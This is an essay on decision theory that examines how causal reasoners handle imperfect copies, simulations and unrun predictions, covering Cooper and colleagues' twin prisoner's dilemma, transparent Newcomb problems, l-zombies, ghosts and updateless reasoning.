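The theorems about causal reasoners all assume that whatever depends on the agent is an exact copy of it. Cooper and colleagues ask what happens without that assumption. They call each part of the world that varies with the agent's policy a "dependant". A dependence function links the dependant's policy to the agent's, and it can be linear or nonlinear.

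In the main example, the police have caught the twins Dorothea and Theodora robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by keeping quiet or defect by testifying against the other. Because of a sleeping drug, Theodora faces the choice twice and can't remember the first time when she faces the second. She counts as cooperating only if she keeps quiet both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only Theodora does.

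Let *p* be the probability that Dorothea cooperates. Theodora reasons much as she does but is less decisive, and each time she wakes she cooperates with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This rises from 1/6 when Dorothea never cooperates to 5/6 when she always does. Defecting always gains Dorothea 2, whatever her sister does, and Theodora's cooperation is always worth 3 to her. Her policy therefore has an ex ante value of

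2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

A causal reasoner could take account of Theodora by treating her as a simulator of Dorothea. Cooper and colleagues point out that Theodora behaves exactly as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time she woke, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. In this model, six of Dorothea's seven runs are inside her sister. Thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is in one of those six.

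If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two simulations at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Her vote then raises the chance that Theodora cooperates this time from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates the other time, which has probability F(*p*). Altogether, the causal advantage of cooperating is

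(6/7) · 3 · (4/3) · p(1 − p) · F(p) − (1/7) · 2.

As with the driver, this is the slope of the ex ante value divided by the number of runs, which is seven here. Three policies are ratifiable:

| Probability of cooperating | Ex ante value |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy, and a causal reasoner can endorse it, so in that sense the approach works. But she can also endorse never cooperating, because if every other simulation defects, one more vote changes nothing. She can even endorse cooperating 36 per cent of the time, which is the worst policy. That endorsement is at least fragile, because cooperating looks better if she expects to cooperate slightly more often, and defecting looks better if she expects to cooperate slightly less often. An agent that kept adjusting its policy in whichever direction looked better would move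 away from 36 per cent, but it might end up at 0 per cent instead of 88 per cent.

### When will simulations do?

The three-simulation model reproduces F exactly. To see why, we can expand F in powers of *p* and 1 − *p*:

F(p) = (1/6)(1 − p)³ + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (5/6)p³.

Each term corresponds to one possible number of cooperating simulations, from zero to three. Cooper and colleagues prove that an exact model of this kind exists if and only if, for each act, the dependant's probability of choosing it can be written as a polynomial in the agent's probabilities with no negative coefficients.

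Some simple functions fail this test. Suppose Theodora cooperated with probability 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when Dorothea never cooperates and 1 when she tosses a fair coin. If Theodora relied on simulations, she would have to defect whenever every simulation defected, since otherwise she would sometimes cooperate at *p* = 0. But at *p* = 1/2, any finite number of simulations will sometimes all defect, so she could not cooperate with probability 1.

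If F is only continuous, simulations can still approximate it. Theodora runs many simulations, observes how often they cooperate and applies F to that frequency. If three out of four cooperate, for instance, she cooperates with probability F(0.75). The best policies of each approximate problem are ratifiable in that problem, and they approach the best policies of the real one as the number of simulations grows. But even very bad policies can be limits of ratifiable ones, because adding many suitable tiny wiggles to the approximations creates many new places where the slope is zero.

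The third kind of model only has to be right about small changes to a policy, because a causal reasoner checking whether a policy is ratifiable needs to know only what would happen if she departed slightly from it. The model can be badly wrong about very different policies. Such a model exists exactly when F is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope in every direction at every point.

A second version of the twins' story needs one of these looser models. Dorothea takes a medicine that has a 20 per cent chance of making her choose at random, so if her policy is *p*, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. Theodora cooperates at both awakenings with that same overall probability. At each single awakening, then, her probability is

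F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1).

A square root isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it. The ex ante value is 2.1 + 0.8*p*, so the best policy is to always cooperate. Near *p* = 1, we can model Theodora as running one simulation each time, then cooperating with probability 0.95 if the simulation cooperates and 0.53 if it defects. Dorothea has a credence of 1/3 in being herself and 2/3 in being a simulation, and given these credences, cooperating is better by 4/15. At *p* = 0, the same model would make Theodora far too cooperative, but this doesn't affect the check.

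This approach requires an odd picture of Theodora, in which the simulations in her head vary with Dorothea's policy although the policy doesn't cause them to. Cooper and colleagues compare this to an equilibrium, in which the beliefs are right given the policy and the policy is right given the beliefs.

### Weighting places by how much they respond

Cooper and colleagues' final proposal, Generalised Generalised Thirding, drops the simulations. It gives each dependant a weight ρ and, for each act *a*, a target policy τ(*a*). These must be chosen so that if the agent's policy moves a tiny fraction ε of the way towards always choosing *a*, the dependant's policy moves a fraction ρε of the way towards τ(*a*).

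The new rule multiplies thirding's count of expected visits to each place by the weight of whichever dependant acts there:

credence in a place = ρ × expected visits to it / the sum of this product over all places.

If the agent is at a place where a dependant acts, choosing *a* makes that dependant follow τ(*a*). When every dependant is an exact copy of the agent, all the weights can be 1, which gives thirding.

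In the second version of the twins' story, Dorothea can have a weight of 0.8, because the medicine leaves her reasoning intact 80 per cent of the time. Theodora can have a weight of 2, and she acts twice. Dorothea's credence in being herself is then 0.8/(0.8 + 4), or 1/6, and her credence in being Theodora is 5/6. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is Theodora, cooperating now raises the chance of cooperation at both awakenings by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.6 to her. The net gain is

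(5/6) · 0.6 − (1/6) · 2 = 1/6.

This is positive at every value of *p*, so always cooperating is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. Cooper and colleagues prove in general that if the dependence functions are differentiable, the ratifiable policies are exactly those at which the slope of the ex ante value is zero or negative in every available direction. The best policy always meets this condition, so it is always ratifiable.

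### Where no beliefs are enough

The guarantee fails if a dependant's policy can jump in response to a small change in the agent's policy. For example, two predictors might each read the agent's code and forecast one-boxing only if the agent is certain to take one box. The opaque box is full unless both predictors forecast two-boxing. The best policy is to be certain to take one box, because any chance of taking both boxes would make both predictors forecast two-boxing and leave the opaque box empty.

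A causal reasoner that expects to follow this policy prefers to take both boxes if it has any credence in being the real agent. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs it $1,000. If it is inside one of the predictors, its choice makes no difference, because the other predictor's forecast is enough to fill the box.

Cooper and colleagues prove that there are problems in which every reasonable theory of self-locating belief fails to support the best policy. They require a reasonable theory to meet two conditions:

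- It is *faithful*. If an exact copy of the agent has some chance of existing, the agent gives some credence to being that copy, and it thinks that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to perform it.
- It is not *fanciful*. The agent gives no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising under its policy.

The two predictors show why the second condition matters. A fanciful agent might suspect that it is inside the second predictor and that the first has already forecast two-boxing. Its choice would then determine whether the box is full, giving it an excellent reason to take one box. But this situation never arises under the policy the agent expects to follow. Allowing such beliefs also wouldn't solve the general problem. Cooper and colleagues show that any theory covering every problem of a certain simple type will, in some of them, endorse every policy that gives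 each act some chance, even though some of those policies are better than others.

If each predictor instead ran the agent once and predicted whatever it chose, the chance of an empty opaque box would change smoothly with the agent's probability of taking both boxes. The box would be empty only if both simulations took both, so the best policy would be to take both one time in 2,000. A causal reasoner would be indifferent between one box and both at exactly that policy, so it could endorse the policy.

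This assumes that the runs randomize independently. Cooper and colleagues use a different game to show that they can't drop this assumption. An agent may buy one of two boxes for $1. A predictor has already simulated the agent and put $3 in the box that the simulation didn't buy, or in a random box if the simulation bought neither. If the agent and the simulation toss separate coins, the agent should buy a box at random, which gains it 50 cents on average. If they share a coin, they always pick the same box, so the agent's box is always empty and the best policy is to buy nothing.

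A causal reasoner can't endorse that policy. If it expects to buy nothing, it believes the $3 is equally likely to be in either box, so each box is worth $1.50 and costs $1. If it is the simulation, its choice doesn't matter, since the real agent won't buy anything. Any credence in being the real agent is therefore enough to make it buy.

The assumption is a strong one for programs. A deterministic program such as S can't randomize. A program that seems to choose at random usually calculates its choices from a starting number, and a predictor that copies this number gets the same choices. The assumption doesn't matter for Newcomb's problem, because the best policy there involves no randomness.

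### Locations or accounts?

Even when these methods succeed, they don't settle what the agent should believe about where it is. A model with three simulations can always be given a fourth that Theodora ignores. Suppose Newcomb's predictor ran S a hundred times and used only the first result. S's credence in being the real agent would fall from 1/2 to 1/101. The advantage of one-boxing would fall from $499,500 to about $9,891, but one-boxing would still be better.

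The second version of the twins' story already has several sets of beliefs, all of which support always cooperating:

| Way of modelling Theodora | Credence in being Dorothea | Advantage of cooperating at *p* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One simulation at each awakening | 1/3 | 4/15 |
| Weights of 0.8 and 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| *N* simulations at each awakening, for large *N* | 1/(2N + 1) | about 0.8/(2N + 1) |

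The slope of the ex ante value is 0.8 in every row. Each model divides this slope by a different total weight, which changes the apparent size of the advantage but not its sign.

If we read these credences as real beliefs about location, there is a fact about how many runs of Dorothea her sister contains, and at most one of the models is correct about it. Dorothea may not be able to find out which, but she doesn't need to, since they all lead to the same choice. This reading makes good sense for a predictor that actually simulates the agent. Someone could inspect the machine and count a hundred runs, and a thirder who knew the count should have a credence of 1/101 in being the real agent.

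Alternatively, the credences could just be bookkeeping. The decision depends on each credence multiplied by the effect the agent would have in that place, and many pairs of factors give the same product, as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both give 12. On this reading, a weight of 0.8 is no stranger than any other, even though an agent can't be 0.8 of a run. Cooper and colleagues also find dependence functions for which a certain weight works but no model with that few simulations does, so a weight isn't always a count of simulations.

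The accounting reading fits Theodora better, since nothing in the story suggests that she runs anything, and no fact about her favours one row of the table over another. The case is even clearer if the twins wear different shoes. Cooper and colleagues deliberately let an agent give credence to being in places where it would see something else, because otherwise the best policy may not be ratifiable. A Dorothea who sees that her shoes are red would then have to give some credence to being a sister who is wearing blue ones. This is absurd as a belief about who she is, but it makes sense as an accounting entry which records that her sister's choice varies with hers.

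A causal reasoner can't adopt the accounting reading without changing its decision rule. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a 2008 blog post, reports but rejects the view that in cases like Beauty's, an agent's credences can differ from the odds at which it should bet. If that view is right, Dorothea could be certain that she is Dorothea and still use 1/6 when deciding what to do. But CDT requires agents to act on what they believe, and she doesn't believe the 1/6. She would be following a rule with the same form as CDT but different numbers.

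It isn't clear why she would work out these weights. She gets them from the slope of F, and F already describes how Theodora's policy varies with hers, whether or not the relationship is causal. She could use F to calculate the ex ante value of each policy and choose the policy with the highest value. In the first version of the story, she would then choose 0.88, whereas causal reasoning with her carefully chosen credences might still lead her never to cooperate.

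## What if the only run is inside a prediction that does not come true?

A predictor may need to know what an agent would do in a certain situation, and then prevent that situation because of what it predicts. If any run of the agent faces the situation, that run is inside the prediction.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is the simplest example. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large one if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing the money. Here the predictor finds out by running S, the agent's program, on the input "full":

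```
def world():
    forecast = S("full")              # the model sees a full box
    box = "full" if forecast == "one" else "empty"
    choice = S(box)                   # the agent sees the real box
    prize = 1000000 if box == "full" else 0
    return prize if choice == "one" else prize + 1000
```

Suppose S takes both boxes whatever it sees. The first call, inside the predictor, receives "full" and returns "both", so the predictor leaves the large box empty and the second call receives "empty". If an agent like this sees a million dollars, it can conclude that it is in the predictor's model and that the real box will be empty. An agent that takes one box sees the money in both calls and can't tell which call it is in.

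This gives a causal reasoner a good reason to take one box. Let *p* be the probability that it does so on seeing a full box, and suppose that it takes both on seeing an empty one. Suppose also that the model wants the real agent to have the money, and that the two runs randomize independently. The model always sees a full box and the real agent sees one with probability *p*, so thirding gives the agent a credence of 1/(1 + *p*) in being the model. If it is the model, taking one box gains the real agent 1,000,000 − 1,000*p* dollars. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

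(1,000,000 − 2,000p) / (1 + p) dollars.

This is $1,000,000 for an agent that expected to take both boxes, $499,000 for an agent that expected to take only one, and positive for every agent in between.

An agent that is sure it isn't a model has no such reason. Causal decision theory (CDT) then recommends both boxes, as usual. Here evidential decision theory (EDT) does too, because an agent that can already see the million has no use for further evidence that it is there. (If the predictor is perfect, EDT strictly has no verdict, since nobody ever takes both boxes after seeing a full one in the room. A tiny error rate fixes this.)

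Dawn Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, asks whether an evidential reasoner could commit itself to one-boxing before it looks in the boxes. It might put $1,001 in escrow, to be returned only if it takes one box. That would work, but a short-sighted reasoner has no reason to do it. One-boxing is correlated with getting a million dollars whether or not there is a deposit, so even a small fee would deter the reasoner. To have a reason to make the deposit, it must foresee that it would otherwise take both boxes.

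### What the model sees

Drescher then considers an agent that might be in a simulation, and compares several ways to run the simulation. The agent can base its choice on whether the large box is full or empty, so it has four possible policies. A one-boxer always takes one box and a two-boxer always takes both. A conformist takes one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty, and a rebel does the opposite.

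The predictor can show its model a full box, an empty box, or each in turn. It can also start with either at random and show the other only if the first answer doesn't fit, as when the model takes both boxes after seeing a full one. Conformists and rebels can leave the predictor without a clear forecast, so it needs a default, and Drescher finds an empty box the more natural one. With that default, the real agent wins these amounts:

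| Policy | Model sees full box | Model sees empty box | Model sees both | Second box only if needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500,500 on average |
| Rebel | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $0 |

Drescher concludes that CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box once the agent takes seriously that it may be in the simulation. If the simulated agent sees both boxes, the probability of being in a simulation is 2/3 under both thirding and Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, because an agent with no idea how it will choose expects one simulated view of a full box and, on average, half a real one. If the predictor shows the second box only when needed, the two rules give different probabilities, but Drescher puts both above 1/2. The calculation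 is more complicated for agents that know their own inclinations. For example, a committed one-boxer who sees an empty box has strong evidence that it is in a simulation.

But the conclusion doesn't hold for every column of the table. If the model sees only an empty box, an agent that sees a full one must be in the room, so under CDT and EDT it should take both boxes. An agent that sees an empty box may be the model, so under both theories it should take only one. These two choices make up the rebel policy, which is the best one in that column.

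If the predictor tests its model with the box full and again with the box empty, a causal reasoner can get stuck. Suppose it expects to take both boxes in either test. Changing its answer in just one test would only trigger the default, so it has no reason to change either answer. An evidential reasoner escapes if it treats its choice when the box is full as evidence about its choice when the box is empty. The causal reasoner also escapes if the predictor runs the second test only when needed. The predictor may start with the full box, and then a single answer of "one" is enough to fill the real box.

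The default matters too. If the box is full by default, a rebel whose model saw both boxes would get $1,001,000. Drescher suggests that the predictor could discourage rebels by leaving *both* boxes empty for them. But a rebel who saw two empty boxes would know that it was in the room, because no simulation shows two empty boxes.

### You, or a simulation of you

In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, Leong points out that a perfect predictor never lets a two-boxer see a full box. If we take "you see a full box" literally, only one choice is possible and there is nothing to decide. To get a real decision, we have to read it as "you see a full box, or the predictor simulates you seeing one". Leong accepts this reading but denies that you might *be* the simulation, because the model may be too crude. Leong gave the same reason in the debate with Demski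 about what counts as an instance of an agent.

One commenter wrote a short program in which two-boxing is a consistent outcome and asked which part of it Leong rejected. Leong accepted the code but objected to treating "you" and "you or a simulation of you" as the same without an argument. By analogy, someone who sells you a CD as signed by Michael Jackson has lied if the signature is forged, even if it matches the real one atom for atom.

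The CD example shows that two indistinguishable things can still be different. But a causal reasoner in front of a full box only needs to be unsure whether it is the real agent or the predictor's model, and Leong doesn't claim that an agent can always tell. Leong describes the case from the outside, where anyone can see which signature is genuine, but the agent is more like the buyer, who can't. If the model is too crude for anyone to be it, Leong's objection succeeds, but then the agent isn't in the buyer's position.

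### Programs that nobody runs

A predictor that works by proof may never run S on the input "full". If it proves that S would take both boxes, it leaves the large box empty, and S does not run on that input anywhere.

In 2014, Benja Fallenstein named programs like this "l-zombies" (the "l" is for "logical"). An l-zombie is a person who could have existed but doesn't, or more precisely, a program that would go through that person's thoughts if anyone ran it, but that nobody ever runs. Fallenstein supposes that such programs aren't conscious. One of the thoughts would be "I have experiences, so I can't be an l-zombie". You would reason in the same way, so the reasoning may not prove anything.

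If it proves nothing, you should be almost certain that you are an l-zombie unless the universe is enormous, because a smaller universe contains only a minute fraction of all possible minds. Fallenstein suspects that the universe is big enough to contain every possible human brain, but wanted an answer that didn't rely on this.

Accepting the inference is still right. If everyone accepts it, the l-zombies are wrong and the real people are right, so every conscious thought on the subject is true. The l-zombies' errors do no harm as long as nothing in the real world depends on what they would do.

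A predictor can make something depend on a run that occurs only inside a prediction that does not come true. In Fallenstein's example, which is counterfactual mugging with higher stakes, Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. It tells you the coin landed heads and asks whether to save humanity or destroy it. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have done the opposite of whatever it predicted you would say after heads. Someone who would answer "destroy" therefore gives humanity a 99.9 per cent chance of survival, and someone who would answer "save" gives it 0.1 per cent.

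Fallenstein thinks "destroy" is probably the right answer, even if Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and tails would have turned Alpha Centauri purple. You have always known that Alpha Centauri isn't purple, so you never had a reason to turn yourself into someone who answers "destroy". But Fallenstein also thinks you should be deeply sad as you say it, because humanity is doomed if you are really hearing Omega announce heads. Your policy very probably saves humanity, but in the worlds where it does, nobody conscious ever hears that announcement.

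Several commenters objected that an l-zombie can't be wrong about anything. To call it wrong, we take what it would say in a world where somebody runs it, where it would be right, and compare that with a world where nobody does. Another commenter replied that a program has an output whether or not anyone runs it, just as pi has a googolth digit whether or not anyone calculates it.

I think both points are correct. S does have an output for the input "full", and the predictor proves what that output is. But an output that nothing produces is no more a belief than a digit of pi is, so it can't be a mistaken belief. I can therefore safely infer from the fact that I think that something is running me. If a predictor might be running a model of me, though, I can't safely infer from seeing a million dollars that the money is in front of me.

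A later commenter, haskallcurry, thinks l-zombies are a problem for any theory on which simulating a mind makes it conscious, and concludes that software can't be conscious. This doesn't seem to follow if unrun programs have no thoughts. On such theories, a simulation has a mind only when it runs, so they are compatible with an l-zombie having no mind.

### Inputs that never arrive

If nobody can be an l-zombie, we need another way to say what its output is. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (Leong, 2018) offers a good one, using Parfit's hitchhiker. In that problem, a driver who is never wrong about who will pay on reaching the city leaves anyone who won't in the desert. Asking what a hitchhiker who never pays would do in the city therefore supposes a contradiction, since the driver would not have taken him there, and anything follows from a contradiction.

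We could make the driver slightly fallible, for example by having them draw a number from 1 to 10,000, pick up everybody on a 1 and predict perfectly otherwise. A hitchhiker who never pays could then reach the city, so the question makes sense. But agents might reasonably treat a driver who is never wrong differently from one who occasionally is. Leong's solution is to ask how the hitchhiker's program responds to an *input* that represents the city. The program can have a response to that input even if the world can never supply the input. Leong later realized that updateless decision theory (UDT) already works like this, because its table of responses has entries for observations that the agent could never consistently make.

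Nesov devised a stranger case, in which the agent's answer applies to a situation that it knows it isn't in. You are taking a test that asks whether a complicated number Q is even. You don't know, so you use a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time. It displays "even", and you write that down. Omega then asks you to decide what it will write on the answer sheet in the situation where the calculator displayed "odd" instead. You are 99 per cent sure that Q is even, and Q is the same number in both situations, so "even" looks like the obvious answer.

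According to UDT, you should answer "odd". Suppose 100 people take the same test, with the same Q, which is even. The calculator displays "even" for 99 of them and "odd" for one. Each group decides what goes on the other group's sheets. If they all go by their own calculators, the person who saw "odd" puts "odd" on 99 sheets, and 99 of the 100 answers are wrong. If they all defer to the other group's calculators, 99 are right.

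Under UDT, you should still defer to the other calculator even if it fails one time in ten and you checked Q by a method that fails once in a trillion times. This suggests that what you learn by observation is good evidence only in the situation where you observed it, even when it concerns a fact of arithmetic that couldn't be different elsewhere.

### Ghosts

In *Decision Theory but also Ghosts* (2022), the blogger eva would rather have the agent doubt its own existence than reason about contradictions. A "ghost" has experiences but isn't physically real, like a character in a story or the friend you imagine when you wonder what they will say. An agent that may be a ghost can use ordinary causal reasoning throughout, as in the simulation argument. If it sees something that should be impossible, it concludes that it is inside somebody's prediction and does whatever helps its real self.

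According to eva, you can't rule out being a ghost, because a ghost could use any argument that you could. Suppose you choose a password, "potato", that nobody else ever learns. Someone predicting you may imagine you with a different password, and the imagined you would take that password as equally good proof of being real. The detail of your experience doesn't prove you are real either, because a crude model might just contain a line of code stating that it looked for details and found them.

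The crude model seems to me to count against the argument, because it hasn't looked for anything and I can. One commenter objected that eva had assumed ghosts are conscious, and eva replied that they need only *believe* they are. But a stored line reading "I found details" is no more a belief than the output of a program that nobody runs. A model detailed enough to check its surroundings would be a better example, but it would be an ordinary run inside a predictor.

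Like any other model, a ghost needs a reason to care about its real self. In MacAskill's Bomb case, eva's ghosts would choose a painful simulated death to save their real selves a small amount of money, and eva admits not knowing how they come to prefer this.

### No credence, some credence or no location

An agent can deal with a run that exists only in a failed prediction in three main ways. It can give no credence to being that run, count that run among the places where it might be, or choose a policy without asking where it is.

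The most natural rule is to give no credence to impossible situations, and Cooper and colleagues require this by banning fanciful beliefs. The rule is easy to misapply to transparent boxes. An agent that always takes both boxes can't be in the room in front of a full box, so the ban covers that situation. But if the predictor runs S on "full", a machine carries out that run, so the ban doesn't cover being that run, even though the box in it is fictitious. Their faithfulness condition requires the agent to give some credence to being that run.

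If the predictor only proves a theorem about S, there is no such run and the ban has its full effect. An agent that sees a full box is certain that it is in the room, so under CDT it takes both boxes. The predictor proves this and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Under the ban, an agent that expects to take both boxes also regards a full box as impossible, so its beliefs don't determine where it would be if it saw one. Yet the predictor needs to work out how the agent would respond to a full box.

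Treating the unrun model as a possible location would fill the gap, but nothing determines how much credence to give it. The amount matters for an agent with fixed prizes, although eva claims that any amount above zero will do because a ghost that is barely real has correspondingly enormous influence. For example, an agent might give a ghost one ten-thousandth of the weight of a real run, with the box full with the same probability *p* that the agent would take one box from it. If the agent expects to take one box, its credence in being a ghost is about 1/10,000. One-boxing then gains about $100 on average and costs about $1,000, so the agent prefers to take both boxes. If it expects to take both, only a ghost could see a full box, so it prefers to take one. The only policy it can stick to is to take one box about 10 per cent of the time, which earns about $101,000 on average. One-boxing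 is stable only if the ghost has a weight of at least 1/999. An agent could choose the weight to make one-boxing stable, but the weight would then be a bookkeeping device rather than a belief about where the agent is.

An agent that chooses the best policy avoids these problems. It compares responses to the input "full", sees that "one" leads to $1,000,000, and returns "one" whether the predictor runs it or proves something about it. But it must know how the forecast depends on its response, which the code makes clear here but is often unclear in other cases. In cases like Nesov's, it also has to act against what it has good reason to believe.

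Another drawback is that an agent can follow a good policy without knowing what is in front of it. Fallenstein accepts that updateless reasoning gives the right choices, but still wanted a picture of what the physical world is probably like. An agent can form one separately, but this makes the policy harder to accept. If the agent knows that the predictor works only by proof, it can be certain that both boxes are real and full, yet under the best policy it still leaves the $1,000 behind.
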